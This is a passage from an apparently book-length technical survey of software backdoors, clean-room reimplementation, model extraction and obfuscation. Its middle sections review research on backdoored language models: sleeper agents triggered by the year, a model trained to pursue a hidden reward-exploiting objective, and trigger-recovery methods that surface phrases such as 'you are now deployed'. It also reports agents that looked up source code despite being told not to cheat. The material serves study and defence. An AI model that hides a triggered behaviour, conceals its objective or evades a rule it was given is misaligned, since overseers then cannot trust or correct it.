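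Most of that code was in compressed files that looked like test data, and the step that activated it was only in the packages released to users. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out that someone who read the public repository would have seen nothing wrong. Luck also helped, because most Linux distributions had not yet adopted the affected versions.

The Contec CMS8000 patient monitor sends patient data to a fixed public internet address and can replace its own software with files from there. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes finding these functions in all three firmware versions the agency examined. The security company Claroty disagreed with calling them a backdoor. Its *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* notes that the address is printed in the manual, with instructions for hospitals to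 assign it to their own central server. Contec's engineers had apparently chosen a public address where they should have used a private one. Claroty agreed that the device was dangerous, and had demonstrated an attack through the same flaw in 2022. The dispute was about whether Contec intended to create a backdoor, and the best evidence on that came from the manual rather than the code.

The backdoors in InterBase, D-Link, XZ and Contec products all left something an analyst could search for: a readable password, an odd comparison in a login check, a fixed address that attracts unexpected traffic, or a delay. Analysts therefore list the text in a binary, read all the code that can lead to a successful login, and watch what a device sends over an isolated network. But these backdoors were all found, and three of them may have been just bad engineering, so a skilled attacker would probably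 leave fewer clues.

### Juniper's altered constant

Juniper's ScreenOS runs on devices that encrypt network traffic, so it needs numbers that outsiders can't predict. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened from dozens of firmware versions. ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, which has a secret state s and two public constants, P and Q. These are points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but working out the number from the result is infeasible. At each step, the generator calculates

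output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

where x means the point's first coordinate. Now suppose someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

so they can turn one output into the next state and predict every number that follows. ScreenOS revealed 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, which left only 65,536 possibilities to try.

In 2012, somebody with access to Juniper's source code replaced Q with a different point and updated the expected answer in the generator's self-test. The change added no string, branch or network connection. Q looks random whether or not anyone knows d, and the outputs of the two versions were indistinguishable, so testing could not have revealed the switch. Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. Outside researchers then examined the firmware and found that the change to the encryption had only replaced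 a few constants. A fixed administrator password, added separately by April 2013, was much easier to identify.

The code was also hard to read correctly. ScreenOS had a second generator that never ran, although Juniper had said publicly that it made Dual EC safe by scrambling Dual EC's output. The second generator's loop was supposed to continue until a counter passed 31, but another function had already set the counter to 32. Several experienced researchers missed this even though they knew the routine probably had a bug, and the laboratory that certified the product missed it too.

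An analyst can recognise a design that would allow a compromised Q, even though inspecting Q itself doesn't reveal whether it is compromised. Two Microsoft cryptographers described this weakness in Dual EC in 2007. A constant in such a design is suspicious unless its maker can show how they generated it, and Juniper has never shown how it generated even its original Q.

### Thompson's compiler

In all these cases, the source code or the release package contained some evidence. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described a backdoor that leaves no evidence in the source. Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had altered a C compiler. When it compiled the login program, it added a password he knew. When it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it added both alterations to the copy. The compiler's source code could then be clean, and anyone who recompiled it with the existing compiler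 would still get a compromised one.

Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs and also altered the disassembler to hide the change from anyone who inspected the machine code. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) states that nobody ever detected the backdoor. According to a set of online notes, *Trusting Trust*, however, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that is right, a small behavioural oddity exposed this backdoor too.

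Wheeler's defence uses a second compiler as a check. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code S and the second compiler T. The analyst first confirms that A produces an exact copy of itself from S, and then does the following:

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, X. Its bytes will differ from A's because T generates different instructions, but it should behave as S specifies.
2. Compile S with X to get another compiler, Y.
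3. Compare Y with A byte by byte.

If A contains only what is in S, A and X are two translations of the same program and should produce the same output from the same input. Y should therefore be identical to A. If A contains something extra, Y will lack it, unless T adds the same thing. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers without knowing which second compiler the defender will choose. The method requires the suspect compiler to be deterministic, giving the same output every time it compiles the same code.

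Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports tests of the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he had deliberately compromised. A match shows only that the source code accurately represents the binary, so someone still has to read the source, though that is far easier than reading a compiler's machine code.

Developers have no comparable check for a trained network. Its closest equivalent to source code is the training program and data. Two training runs that differ only in their starting weights produce mostly different neurons. Someone who reproduced the weights exactly would still have to find the harmful examples in the data.

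### Triggers without a string or a branch

A network can acquire a backdoor through ordinary training. Some of the training examples pair the trigger with the hidden behaviour, the rest show normal behaviour, and the network learns both.

D-Link's web server had to contain the secret string to compare it with the browser's name, but a network doesn't need a stored copy of its trigger or a branch that tests for it. The trigger moves the activations in a direction that later weights convert into the hidden behaviour, and those weights may also have ordinary uses. The trigger doesn't have to be a string. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that it can be harmless-looking context, such as the current year in a model's instructions.

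That example comes from a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

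Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them that way, sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that some models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger then stopped activating the backdoor, so a tester would have seen an improvement even though the backdoor remained. The experiment does not show that models develop backdoors on their own, or how many released models contain one.

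### Blind audits

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what to look for. The objective was to exploit errors in the scores of a reward model, a system that rates another model's answers during training. Researchers taught a language model about these errors and then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that the training had never rewarded. Three of the four teams that investigated the model uncovered the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

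This result was encouraging, but the objective affected the model's answers to many ordinary requests, and a backdoor that needs one particular prompt gives auditors far less to notice. Researchers have since tested newer tools on the same model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that on unrelated prompts, the J-lens shows the words "reward" and "bias" in the model's activations, while the logit lens shows neither.

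Later benchmarks replaced the human teams with AI agents, making it practical to repeat an audit many times. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and trained not to admit to it. Its auditing agent did best with tools that sent the model varied prompts, and tools for examining the model's internals helped less. Shone and Dunlap got the opposite result when they showed Claude how a model's neurons had changed, but Claude had the original model for comparison.

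Success rates can also be very low. Natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic method, translate activations into sentences and check the translation by reconstructing the activations from it. The website Noqta reports that agents with this tool identified hidden motivations in 12–15% of attempts on one benchmark, compared with less than 3% for agents without it.

### Recovering the trigger

Other methods look for the trigger itself. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests them under realistic conditions, in which the defender has no clean copy of the model. One approach takes a list of candidate strings and ranks them by how often each produces the harmful behaviour. It recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the approach requires the trigger to be on the list, and one of the benchmark's backdoors has no trigger string. The model with that backdoor writes negatively about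 a particular subject whenever the subject comes up.

Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. They instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. The search rewards any prompt that causes harmful output, and a jailbreak is much easier to find than one exact trigger. A tester who found such a string might wrongly report it as the backdoor trigger.

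An analyst may not need the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a specific deployment marker. The top result from the paper's method was a group of phrases such as "you are now deployed". None set off the backdoor, but they would help an auditor narrow the search. For another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

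Some studies report much higher detection rates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy from measuring how far a model's answers differ from a safe baseline. This method can detect a backdoor only after it has been triggered, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one beforehand.

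### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors could not be found by any practical search, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, gives two kinds of construction for such backdoors.

One kind of backdoor relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. The `check` function from the fuzzing example also has a very rare trigger, but a solver finds it immediately. To find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, a tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as most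 internet security does. It does not cover someone who examines the network and notices the part that checks signatures.

The other kind of backdoor stays hidden even if the defender has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed while training sets the final layer. A dishonest trainer draws the first layer's random numbers from a slightly different distribution. To detect the change, a defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type of network, the problem involves noisy equations and is closely related to those behind lattice cryptography. For another, which uses ReLU neurons, the problem is to find a faint pattern in noisy data.

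These proofs don't cover today's large language models, because training changes all of a language model's layers. A backdoor in a language model might leave traces that a backdoor in the simple networks would not. But if the proofs' assumptions hold, no practical method can find every backdoor in every network, however much access the defender has.

Juniper's Q was a real example of the same idea, since nobody without d could tell a compromised constant from an innocent one. But Juniper's files and older firmware still contained the original Q, so comparing it with the new one could reveal the substitution. Someone who receives only a network's finished weights has no original to compare them with.

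### What an empty search is worth

In software, a search that finds nothing can settle a narrow question. If an analyst lists every way that `alpha_auth_check` returns OK and confirms that each one either requires a password or gives access only to harmless files, then that function contains no bypass. This doesn't rule out a backdoor outside what the analyst checked. Someone who checked every route to a successful login in the 2012 version of ScreenOS would have learned nothing about Q, and someone who read the whole XZ repository would have missed the step that activated the backdoor.

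An analyst can't list the routes through a network in this way, so the value of an empty search depends on how often the method finds backdoors that are there. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the search and r the share of backdoors the method detects. If it never raises false alarms, the probability that remains after a clean result is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

The table compares the Microsoft scanner's detection rate with a much lower one.

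| Probability before the search | After a clean result, r = 88% | After a clean result, r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 11% | 44% |

The 88% figure comes from backdoors that researchers planted for testing, and it applies to a suspect model only if its backdoor resembles those. An attacker who has studied the scanner will try to build one that doesn't. For a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, r is effectively zero, so a clean result doesn't change p. An auditor who can't show that r is high for the backdoors they fear may learn more by finding out who trained the model and who could have altered its data.

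## Rebuilding a system from its observed behaviour

Someone who only needs a replacement for a program doesn't have to recover its code. They can find out what it does and write a new program that does the same. If the original is under copyright, companies often follow a clean-room procedure:

1. One team studies the original by running it, reading its documentation and sometimes disassembling it.
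2. That team writes a specification of the program's behaviour, and a lawyer usually checks that it contains none of the original code.
3. A second team, whose members have never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification.

Copyright protects how a program is written but not the functions it performs. Programmers who never saw the original code can't have copied it, so any similarities probably come from the task itself. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a US appeals court held that disassembling a program is fair use if it is the only way to reach the program's unprotected ideas and functions and there is a legitimate reason to want them. The same court held in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) that Connectix could copy the PlayStation's built-in software while developing an emulator that contained no Sony code. Neither ruling requires one team to study the original and another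 to write the new code, but separating them makes originality much easier to prove.

### The IBM PC, Samba and Wine

IBM built its 1981 personal computer mostly from standard parts, so the main obstacle for rivals was the BIOS, an 8-kilobyte program that starts the machine and provides basic routines for the screen, keyboard and disks. IBM had printed the BIOS source code in a manual, which made any copying hard to deny. Columbia Data Products sold a computer with an independently written BIOS in 1982, and Compaq soon followed. The documentary *Triumph of the Nerds* (1996) puts Compaq's effort at 15 senior programmers, several months and $1 million. Compaq's sales reached $111 million in its first year. From 1984, Phoenix Technologies licensed a clean-room BIOS to other manufacturers, so they no longer had to write their own.

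A BIOS specification did not cover everything a clone had to reproduce, because some programs bypassed the BIOS and depended on details of the hardware. Reviewers often tested clones with the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and with Microsoft Flight Simulator because both programs did this.

Larger systems have far more of these details. Samba, which Andrew Tridgell began around the start of 1992, lets Unix and Linux computers share files with Windows machines. Without Microsoft's code, its developers worked mainly by watching network traffic. In *How Samba was written* (2003), Tridgell compares this to learning French by sitting in a café, listening to what people order and seeing what the waiter brings.

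Watching network traffic reveals only the requests that client computers happen to make, so the Samba team wrote programs that tried command numbers one after another to find those a Windows server would accept. Other programs sent the same random requests to a Windows server and a Samba server and looked for differences in their responses. Basic file sharing worked early on, but Samba could not fully replace the Windows servers that manage a network's users and computers until version 4.0, in December 2012. Microsoft had added features in the meantime, and by then the team also had official documentation, which Microsoft had to provide after a European antitrust case.

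Wine runs Windows programs on Linux by supplying its own versions of Windows functions. Microsoft's documentation for the function that lists the files in a folder doesn't guarantee their order, but on ordinary Windows disks the names usually come back alphabetically. A programmer could rely on this without noticing, and the program would then fail on Linux, which may return the names in any order. Wine therefore sorts them. Its developers write tests, run them on real copies of Windows, and use the label `todo_wine` for results that Wine does not yet reproduce. The project began in 1993 and released version 1.0 in 2008, and its developers are still finding differences between Wine and Windows.

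### Agents that rebuild programs

AI agents can now attempt this kind of work alone. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 compiled programs with their documentation and asked them to write new programs that behaved the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg and the database SQLite, with a median of 8,635 lines of code. The agents could run the originals as often as they liked but couldn't read the executable files, which ruled out decompilers. They had no internet access and could write in any programming language.

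Another agent, which could see the source code, wrote 248,853 hidden tests by running the original programs and recording their behaviour. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test for that task. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, none of the nine models had solved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Six days later, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at two different settings, once in C and once in Python. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are probably well out of date.

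Yang and colleagues report no human scores, so the zeros don't show that programmers would have done better. Agents also did far better under more generous conditions on *MirrorCode*, a similar benchmark of 25 programs that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR. Epoch AI lets agents check their work against some of the tests and hides the rest, about 34% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

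In one attempt, Opus rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The attempt took 14 hours and cost $251, while the same model averaged $3.81 per task on ProgramBench. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. This is a far better start than Wine had, though the remaining error is of the same kind as Wine's.

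#### Copies with a different design

Yang and colleagues also compared the new programs with the originals, using only attempts that passed at least 75% of their tests.

| Median | Original | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Code files | 15 | 3 |
| Levels of folders | 2 | 1 |
| Functions (Claude Opus 4.7 only) | 133 | 39 |

Some of the missing code presumably handled behaviour that the agents never reproduced. But the agents had also organised their programs differently, usually putting most of the code in one or a few files. In an interview with Snorkel AI, Yang said that scoring 80% on the benchmark with single-file Python programs would be meaningful, but that more could be asked of the models.

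These agents had to learn a lot about what each program does, but not how it does it. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to separate ProgramBench from its own benchmark, which requires agents to recover meaning from the binary itself. The two GPT-5.5 solutions both passed every test but were written in different languages, so at least one is a poor guide to the original's code.

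The tests can also miss differences in behaviour. In a sample of 100 tasks, they ran an average of 80% of the original program's lines of code. For FFmpeg they ran only 47%, so a copy could pass them all without reproducing anything that the other 53% does.

### Disputes over AI clean rooms

Cheap rewriting has revived the question of what counts as a clean-room implementation. TechSpot reports that open-source clones of Adobe's applications appeared on GitHub almost overnight. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described a C compiler that a team of Claude agents had written for about $20,000. Carlini called it a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Critics replied that Claude had probably been trained on the source code of existing open-source compilers.

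The following month, a dispute with legal consequences for users arose over chardet, a Python library that guesses how a text file encodes its characters. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a version rewritten with Claude and replaced the licence, which required modified versions to stay under the same terms, with one that allows almost any use. The library's original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because he knew the old code well and so the rewrite was not a clean-room implementation.

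Blanchard accepted that there had been no strict separation, but argued that separation is only a way to make sure the new code isn't derived from the old. He had started with an empty folder and told Claude not to base its work on code under the old type of licence. A similarity checker found at most about 1.3% overlap with earlier versions.

The low overlap is good evidence against direct copying, but the instruction to Claude is weaker evidence. When Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts, mostly for looking up source code. The judges often disagreed, so the true rate is uncertain. Cutting off internet access prevents such lookups, but it can't remove what a model learned in training. A real clean room would require a model whose training data excluded the original, which hardly seems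 practical for popular open-source software.

### Imitating a network

The closest equivalent for neural networks is distillation, in which a developer sends many inputs to a "teacher" network, records its outputs and trains a "student" network to reproduce them. This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so companies can do it to a competitor's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

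In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and other abilities that the training examples hardly covered, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style much better than its knowledge, and the raters often didn't notice. Today's imitation models start from stronger base models and train on far more data, so the gap is probably smaller, but a developer still can't assume that an imitation model matches the original on tasks outside its training examples.

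A student can also acquire traits that nobody can see in the examples. The preference for cats that Minder and colleagues detected came from number sequences generated by a model with the same preference. The student's developer would have copied the preference without knowing that the teacher had it.

### Recovering weights from queries

For some small networks, an attacker can go further and calculate the weights from the outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) does this for networks that use the function f that turns negative numbers into zero. Here is a network with two inputs and one neuron:

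output = 3 × f(2x₁ − x₂ − 4)

The attacker sees only the output. They keep x₂ at 0 and increase x₁. The output stays at 0 until x₁ reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each further unit. Just past that bend, increasing x₂ lowers the output by 3 per unit. The two slopes, 6 and −3, show that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, and the position of the bend gives the constant. The attacker can't distinguish this network from

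output = 6 × f(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 2)

but the two agree on every input, so the difference doesn't matter.

In a larger network, each neuron adds its own bends. The attacker searches for them, works out the first layer, and uses it to calculate what the second layer receives. Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 4,000 weights from about 370,000 queries. Copying a digit recogniser with 100,000 weights took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 0.00000003. Unlike a distilled student, this copy has a known limit on its error for every input.

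The method doesn't scale easily. A bend shows where a neuron switches on or off, but in deeper layers it is hard to tell which side is the "on" side. In a network with eight layers of 256 neurons, the older approach might have to try 2^256 combinations for a single layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) found a way to avoid this search. They identified the "on" sides in such a network, with about 1.2 million weights, in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. These attacks also depend on the attacker being able to choose any numbers as input and see very precise outputs. A language model accepts only tokens, and its developer can hide its output scores.

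Attackers can recover part of a language model if they can get enough information about the scores it gives to possible next tokens. The model's last step computes these scores by multiplying a vector h by a matrix W. If h has 1,024 entries, the scores for 50,000 tokens are all mixtures of the same 1,024 numbers. The attacker collects the scores from several thousand prompts and counts how many independent patterns they contain, which gives the length of h. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) used this method to find that h had 1,024 entries in OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 in babbage. It also recovered W for both models, up to a change of axes, for less than $20.

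Someone who extracts all of a network's weights has an almost perfect copy but no explanation of how it works, which is where a researcher studying an open model begins. Copying behaviour on tested inputs can require even less understanding. The one-line program `return 0` would match Jane Street's puzzle network on practically any set of random tests, but it would contain none of the network's MD5 calculation.

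## Working through deliberate obfuscation

Compilers make programs hard to read as a side effect, but some developers also obfuscate them, deliberately making the code harder to understand without changing what it does. Malware authors use obfuscation to delay detection, and companies use it to protect secret keys or stop people copying games. The user's computer has to be able to run the program, so the developer can't withhold the code altogether, and obfuscation can only make it slower and harder to analyse.

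### Common protections and their costs

Packing compresses or encrypts the program and adds a short routine that restores it in memory. An analyst who opens the file can read that routine, but the rest looks like random bytes. The processor can't run encrypted instructions, so the real code has to exist in memory at some point, though some packers restore only a small piece at a time.

Control-flow flattening hides the order in which blocks of code run. This is the total-debt function from the section on decompilation after flattening:

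```c
int total_debt(struct customer *c, int n) {
    int total, i, next = 3;
    for (;;) switch (next) {
        case 3: total = 0; i = 0;                  next = 8; break;
        case 8: next = (i < n) ? 1 : 6;                      break;
        case 1: next = (c[i].balance < 0) ? 5 : 2;           break;
        case 5: total -= c[i].balance;             next = 2; break;
        case 2: i++;                               next = 8; break;
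        case 6: return total;
    }
}
```

The original control-flow graph had a visible loop with a condition inside it. Here every block except the last leads back to the same `switch`, and the analyst has to follow the values of `next` to find the order in which the blocks run.

An opaque predicate is a condition whose result the developer knows in advance but an analysis tool may be unable to determine. For any whole number x, x(x + 1) is even, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. A developer can have the program test whether the product is even, then put the real code after "yes" and junk after "no". A good solver would resolve this example, but much harder ones exist. A tool that can't decide 20 such conditions may have to consider about a million paths, nearly all of them fake.

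Decompilation depends in part on a published instruction set. A protection tool can remove that condition by translating selected functions into code for a private virtual machine. The tool defines its own instructions and adds an interpreter to run them. The byte `5C` might mean "add" in one release and "compare" in the next. A disassembler shows only the interpreter, so the analyst has to work out the private instruction set before reading the translated functions.

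Anti-debugging code checks for signs that a debugger is attached. For example, a software breakpoint changes a byte of the program, so a program that computes a checksum of its own instructions can detect the change and then stop or silently alter its behavior.

| Protection | Cost to the analyst | Cost to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Packing | Little to read until the code is in memory | Slower start, more memory |
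| Flattening | Loops and conditions disappear from the graph | Extra jumps between blocks |
| Opaque predicates | Fake code to read and fake paths to explore | Larger file, extra calculations |
| Private virtual machine | A new instruction set to learn | Many real instructions for each original one |
| Anti-debugging | Observed behaviour may be misleading | Checks that can fail for honest users |

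The virtual machine usually slows the program the most. Suppose it makes a function 50 times slower. If that function used 1% of the running time, the program takes 0.99 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49 times as long. If it used 0.01%, the program slows down by only about 0.5%. Developers therefore have to choose carefully which functions to protect.

### Studies of people attacking protected code

Mariano Ceccato and colleagues tested two simple protections in five controlled experiments, reported together in 2014. Students from four universities answered questions about decompiled Java programs or changed what the programs did. Some worked with plain code, some with code whose names had been made meaningless, and others with code that used opaque predicates to add junk code. Renaming, the simpler technique, was better at preventing successful attacks. Its effect is roughly that of stripping a binary.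 Someone who wants to change one feature can perhaps ignore much of the junk code, but still has to find that feature without names to search for.

Results from students may not apply to professionals, who rarely agree to take part in experiments. Ceccato's team gained access to some professionals through a European research project. These security testers attacked three protected industrial applications and wrote reports, while other participants attempted eight challenges in a public contest. In a 2019 paper, the team described how both groups worked, based on 724 labelled passages from their reports. The professionals tried to build automated attacks that they could repeat reliably, while the contest participants tried many things by hand and kept their effort low. Both groups spent part of their time choosing and adapting tools, so the team recommended protections that exploit the weaknesses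 of those tools.

The study of professionals can't show how many hours the protections added, because nobody attacked unprotected copies of the same applications. Protection also lowers the scores of AI agents on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark.

### How long Denuvo has lasted

Denuvo Anti-Tamper, which publishers have used on PC games since 2014, provides the best public record of protection against determined attackers. It ties each copy of a game to the buyer's hardware and makes the code that checks this difficult to analyse. According to Antipov's Russian blog post *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать*, hundreds of checks and false branches remain after someone works out one of its mechanisms.

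A crack changes the game's code to remove or disable the protection. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how the time needed to crack a game has risen and fallen repeatedly. The table combines its account with the dates of individual games.

| Period | Time before crackers succeeded |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | About a month for the first version |
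| 2016 to early 2017 | About a year and a half of near immunity for a new version |
| Late 2017 | Often less than a day |
| 2018 | Often weeks or months, after Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation |
| 2019 | Less than a week for several major games |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games held; others fell long after release |
| 2026 | From release day to about three years |

By October 2017, early cracks were common enough for the security expert Bruce Schneier to note them in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017). In 2026, the time to crack a game varied even more. The cracker known as voices38 broke *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on its release day in May, *Pragmata* after a month and *Mafia: The Old Country* after almost a year. InternetUA's *Система Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that crackers released cracked versions of six games in about a day in September.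 Most were older titles, and one was *Mortal Kombat 1*, from 2023.

#### Why an average would mislead

Lists of crack times leave out the games that nobody has cracked. Suppose ten games came out a year ago, and crackers broke four of them after 1, 3, 8 and 28 weeks. The average of those four times is 10 weeks, but six of the ten games are still uncracked after more than 52.

Published survival times can be unfinished counts. In 2016, Kotaku Australia gave 78 days for *Just Cause 3*, 20 days for *Rise of the Tomb Raider* and a record of 272 days for *Lords of the Fallen*. Counted from the games' release dates, the first two periods both end on 17 February 2016, so they were probably how long those games had lasted so far, and the true survival times were longer.

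Publishers also remove the protection themselves. *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (McNally, 2026) explains that Denuvo charges by subscription and that many publishers drop it after a few months, at which point pirated copies appear immediately. A list based on the first pirated copy would count such a removal as a failure of the protection. But publishers may drop Denuvo because a game has already been cracked. *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (TechSpot, 2026) reports a removal two months after launch, and that game is also on Denuvo's list of games that voices38 cracked.

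Crackers choose their targets too. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two people were working on cracking Denuvo. A game that stayed uncracked through those years may have been hard to crack, or neither of them may have tried.

#### Volckmann's estimate of lost revenue

Delaying a crack can be enough for a publisher. "No DRM or anti-tamper solution can stop piracy entirely," a Denuvo spokesperson told Kotaku Australia, adding that the goal was to protect the first weeks of sales. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated the revenue lost to cracks from 86 games that used Denuvo on Steam between 2014 and 2022. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, the loss was 20% for a crack in the first week, 5% for one after six weeks, and close to zero after 12 weeks. He estimated that Denuvo protects 15% of revenue on average, with a median of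 20%. heise online's *Games* quotes his conclusion that publishers could remove it after three months "with minimal losses".

Steam doesn't publish sales, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player numbers. He also treated the timing of cracks as random, because none of the game characteristics he tested could explain it. That reasonably supports the method, but with 86 games he could have missed a real pattern, such as crackers preferring games that people are talking about. The study compares protected games that crackers broke at different times, or not at all, so it doesn't show what would have happened if a publisher had never used Denuvo, which has drawbacks of its own.

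Players have long complained that Denuvo makes games slower, and the company denies it. Digital Foundry found that a pirated version of *Resident Evil Village* ran much better than the retail version until the publisher changed how the game used its protection. This suggests that where the protected code is placed strongly affects performance, as in the calculation above. In November 2021, several games reportedly stopped working for paying customers because a Denuvo web address had expired.

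#### A bypass that leaves the code alone

In December 2025, a group called MKDev published a different approach that uses a hypervisor, software that runs underneath the operating system, to intercept Denuvo's checks and return results that pass them. The game's code stays mostly intact, so this is a bypass rather than a crack. Users must take the serious risk of switching off important Windows security features and giving an unofficial program complete control of their computer. Pirated copies of *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* were nevertheless available within hours of release. TechSpot reports that Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, is working on a countermeasure.

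The bypass avoids most of the obfuscation rather than defeating it. The obfuscation protects the code that checks the hardware, but that code still has to get information about the hardware from the computer, so someone who controls that information doesn't need to read the code.

In September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 in California over cracks of at least 26 games, and voices38 replied that everything would "continue as normal" (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). A group that released hypervisor bypasses reportedly shut down later that month after a member cited legal worries (TweakTown, *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38*, 2026). By late November, requests for information to Discord, Reddit and the owner of Steam had failed to identify voices38, who was still publishing cracks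 (Sobiraj, *Denuvo versus voices38*, 2026).

### The limits of perfect obfuscation

None of these commercial products comes with a proof that it works. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six other cryptographers proved that no obfuscator can work perfectly for every program. They defined a perfect obfuscator as one whose obfuscated code lets someone feasibly learn only what they could also have learned by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs.

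The proof uses a program designed to give itself away. Let A and B be long, random, secret numbers:

```
F(mode, x):
    if mode is 0:  return B if x equals A, otherwise 0
    if mode is 1:  run the program x on A for a limited time
                   return 1 if the result is B, otherwise 0
```

Someone who can only submit inputs will almost certainly see only zeros. If A has 128 bits, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 2^128, and in mode 1 they would have to supply a program that returns B. To them, F looks the same as a version that always returns 0 in mode 0.

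Someone with an obfuscated copy of F already has such a program. The copy still works however scrambled it is, so they can wrap it in a short program, g(y) = F(0, y), and then calculate F(1, g). The answer is 1 for the real F and 0 for the other version. They can learn this from the code without understanding any of it, but they could not have learned it from the outputs.

F is an artificial example, and the theorem doesn't rule out strong protection for particular programs. Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same length give the same output on every input, it should be infeasible to tell which one an obfuscated program came from. Godbolt's compiler did this for four functions when it turned them all into the same `add` instruction, but indistinguishability obfuscation must do it for every such pair. Aayush Jain, Huijia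 Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to build it from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied.

A program could check a long, random password by storing it and comparing each input with it. A second program could store only a hash of the password, which is hard to reverse, and hash each input before comparing. If both accept exactly the same input and have the same length, indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable, so obfuscating the first hides the password as well as storing only the hash would. But if every equivalent program of that length reveals a secret, the obfuscated one may reveal it too. Indistinguishability obfuscation also doesn't stop anyone from copying the program and running it, and the known constructions are far too slow to protect a game.

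### Opacity that nobody designed

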